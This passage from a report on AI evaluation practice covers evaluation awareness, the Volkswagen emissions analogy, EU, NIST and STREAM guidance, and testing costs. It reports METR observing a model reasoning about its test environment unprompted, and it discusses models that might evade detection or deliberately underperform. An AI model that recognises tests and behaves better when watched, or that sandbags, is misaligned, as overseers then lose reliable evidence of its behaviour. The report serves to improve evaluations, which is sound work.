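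The models in that study were asked to look for tests, which is easier than noticing one unprompted, and a model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour. But METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment without being asked to look for a test. METR found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary pre-release tests cannot rule this out and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

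A performance report should state whether evaluators read the model's reasoning for signs that it knew it was being tested, and whether the model behaved differently when they made the test look more like ordinary work. Records from actual use can provide a further check.

#### Car emissions

Regulators had the same problem with car emissions tests. For years, European laboratories measured exhaust emissions by running cars on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Manufacturers knew the pattern and could tune their engines to it. In 2014, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared road measurements of 15 modern diesel cars. On average, they emitted about seven times the European limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, although such cars passed the laboratory test.

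The following year, Volkswagen admitted installing software that detected when a car was being tested and turned up its emission controls. On the road, some of its American models emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Much of the wider gap between test and road results did not require such software, because a car tuned to a narrow test can pass without cheating and still perform badly on the road. AI developers can likewise tune a model to a benchmark even if the model doesn't detect that it is being tested.

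From September 2017, the EU also required new car models to pass an emissions test on public roads, using portable equipment. At first, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit in this test, or 168 milligrams per kilometre. Diesel cars approved under the new rules have generally emitted far less on the road than their predecessors. Regulators kept the laboratory test because its fixed conditions make cars easy to compare, and used the road test to check that the laboratory results held in real driving. ARC Prize keeps a standard harness for a similar reason.

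### What current guidance requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. For models with systemic risk, signatories must run rigorous and reproducible evaluations, match their elicitation to what realistic attackers could do, and take steps to reduce the chance that a model deliberately underperforms. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find qualified evaluators. They must update their reports when something undermines the conclusions, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models.

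The code comes closest to covering all six requirements, but it serves regulators more than buyers. Companies send the full reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only when these are needed to deal with systemic risks. The code does not set a minimum number of runs, and it is not meant to cover how useful a model is for ordinary work.

In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The guide is also voluntary, and covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The Princeton researchers support much of the draft, including its advice to document the test settings, state uncertainty, qualify claims and consider releasing transcripts. They mainly recommend that NIST address reliability throughout the guide instead of treating it as optional. For example,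 the draft presents the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and precision, but they think repeated runs should be required. They also want evaluators to reword instructions, simulate technical faults, ask agents how confident they are and report the worst failures.

The draft covers only automated benchmarks, so it cannot by itself show whether a client would accept the finished work. A separate NIST draft from August 2026 may help, since it gives organisations a method for designing evaluations around their own needs, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026).

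STREAM is a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and civil society. It sets out what a developer should disclose about a dangerous-capability test, including why the test is relevant to a threat, how evaluators scored it and elicited the model's best performance, how uncertain the results are, and how people performed on the same tasks. It comes with a three-page template, which makes it more practical than most guidance. But the first version covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological risks, and a fully disclosed test can still be invalid, for example because its questions are faulty.

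The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves out two of the hardest parts. It does not cover how to interpret results, and it refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents, such as designing the harness. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government, tries to set disclosure principles that developers, governments and independent researchers could all follow despite their different interests and access. Buyers would gain most from a shared format, because they often have to compare results from suppliers that omit different information.

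### The cost of testing

All this is expensive, though computing is often the smaller part of the cost. Running two versions of a model 42 times each on The Last Ones, at up to 100 million tokens per run, would take at most 8.4 billion tokens, or about $17,000 at an assumed price of $2 per million. That is little for a company that has spent tens of millions of dollars on training, but a noticeable expense for a small charity choosing an office assistant.

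Expert time is harder to buy. OpenAI's first audit involved at least 828 reviews, six for each of 138 problems. If each review took an hour, one person would need about five months of full-time work to check questions that experts had already screened. Realistic tests also need people to build the tasks, read the transcripts and judge the results.

A compute figure costs almost nothing by comparison, which is a practical reason to screen by resources first. Evaluators can save more by testing in stages. Suppose 30 models exceed a compute threshold, a brief test costs $10,000 per model, and a full test costs $200,000. Giving all 30 the full test would cost $6 million. Giving all 30 the brief test and only the best 12 the full test would cost $2.7 million.

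The saving is worthwhile only if the brief test rarely clears a dangerous model. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a brief test that stopped at 10 million and counted only completed attacks would have cleared every model, including Mythos Preview. Evaluators would learn more from the brief test if they counted the steps each model completed. They could then run the full test on any model that came close to completing the attack or improved quickly as its token budget grew.

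Buyers can adjust the amount of testing to how serious a mistake would be. If a clerk will check every invoice before the company pays it, a trial on a few dozen invoices may be enough. An agent that makes payments by itself needs a larger test, repeated runs and a close look at its worst mistakes. The Princeton researchers likewise note that 90% accuracy may be adequate for a system that assists a person but not for one that works alone.
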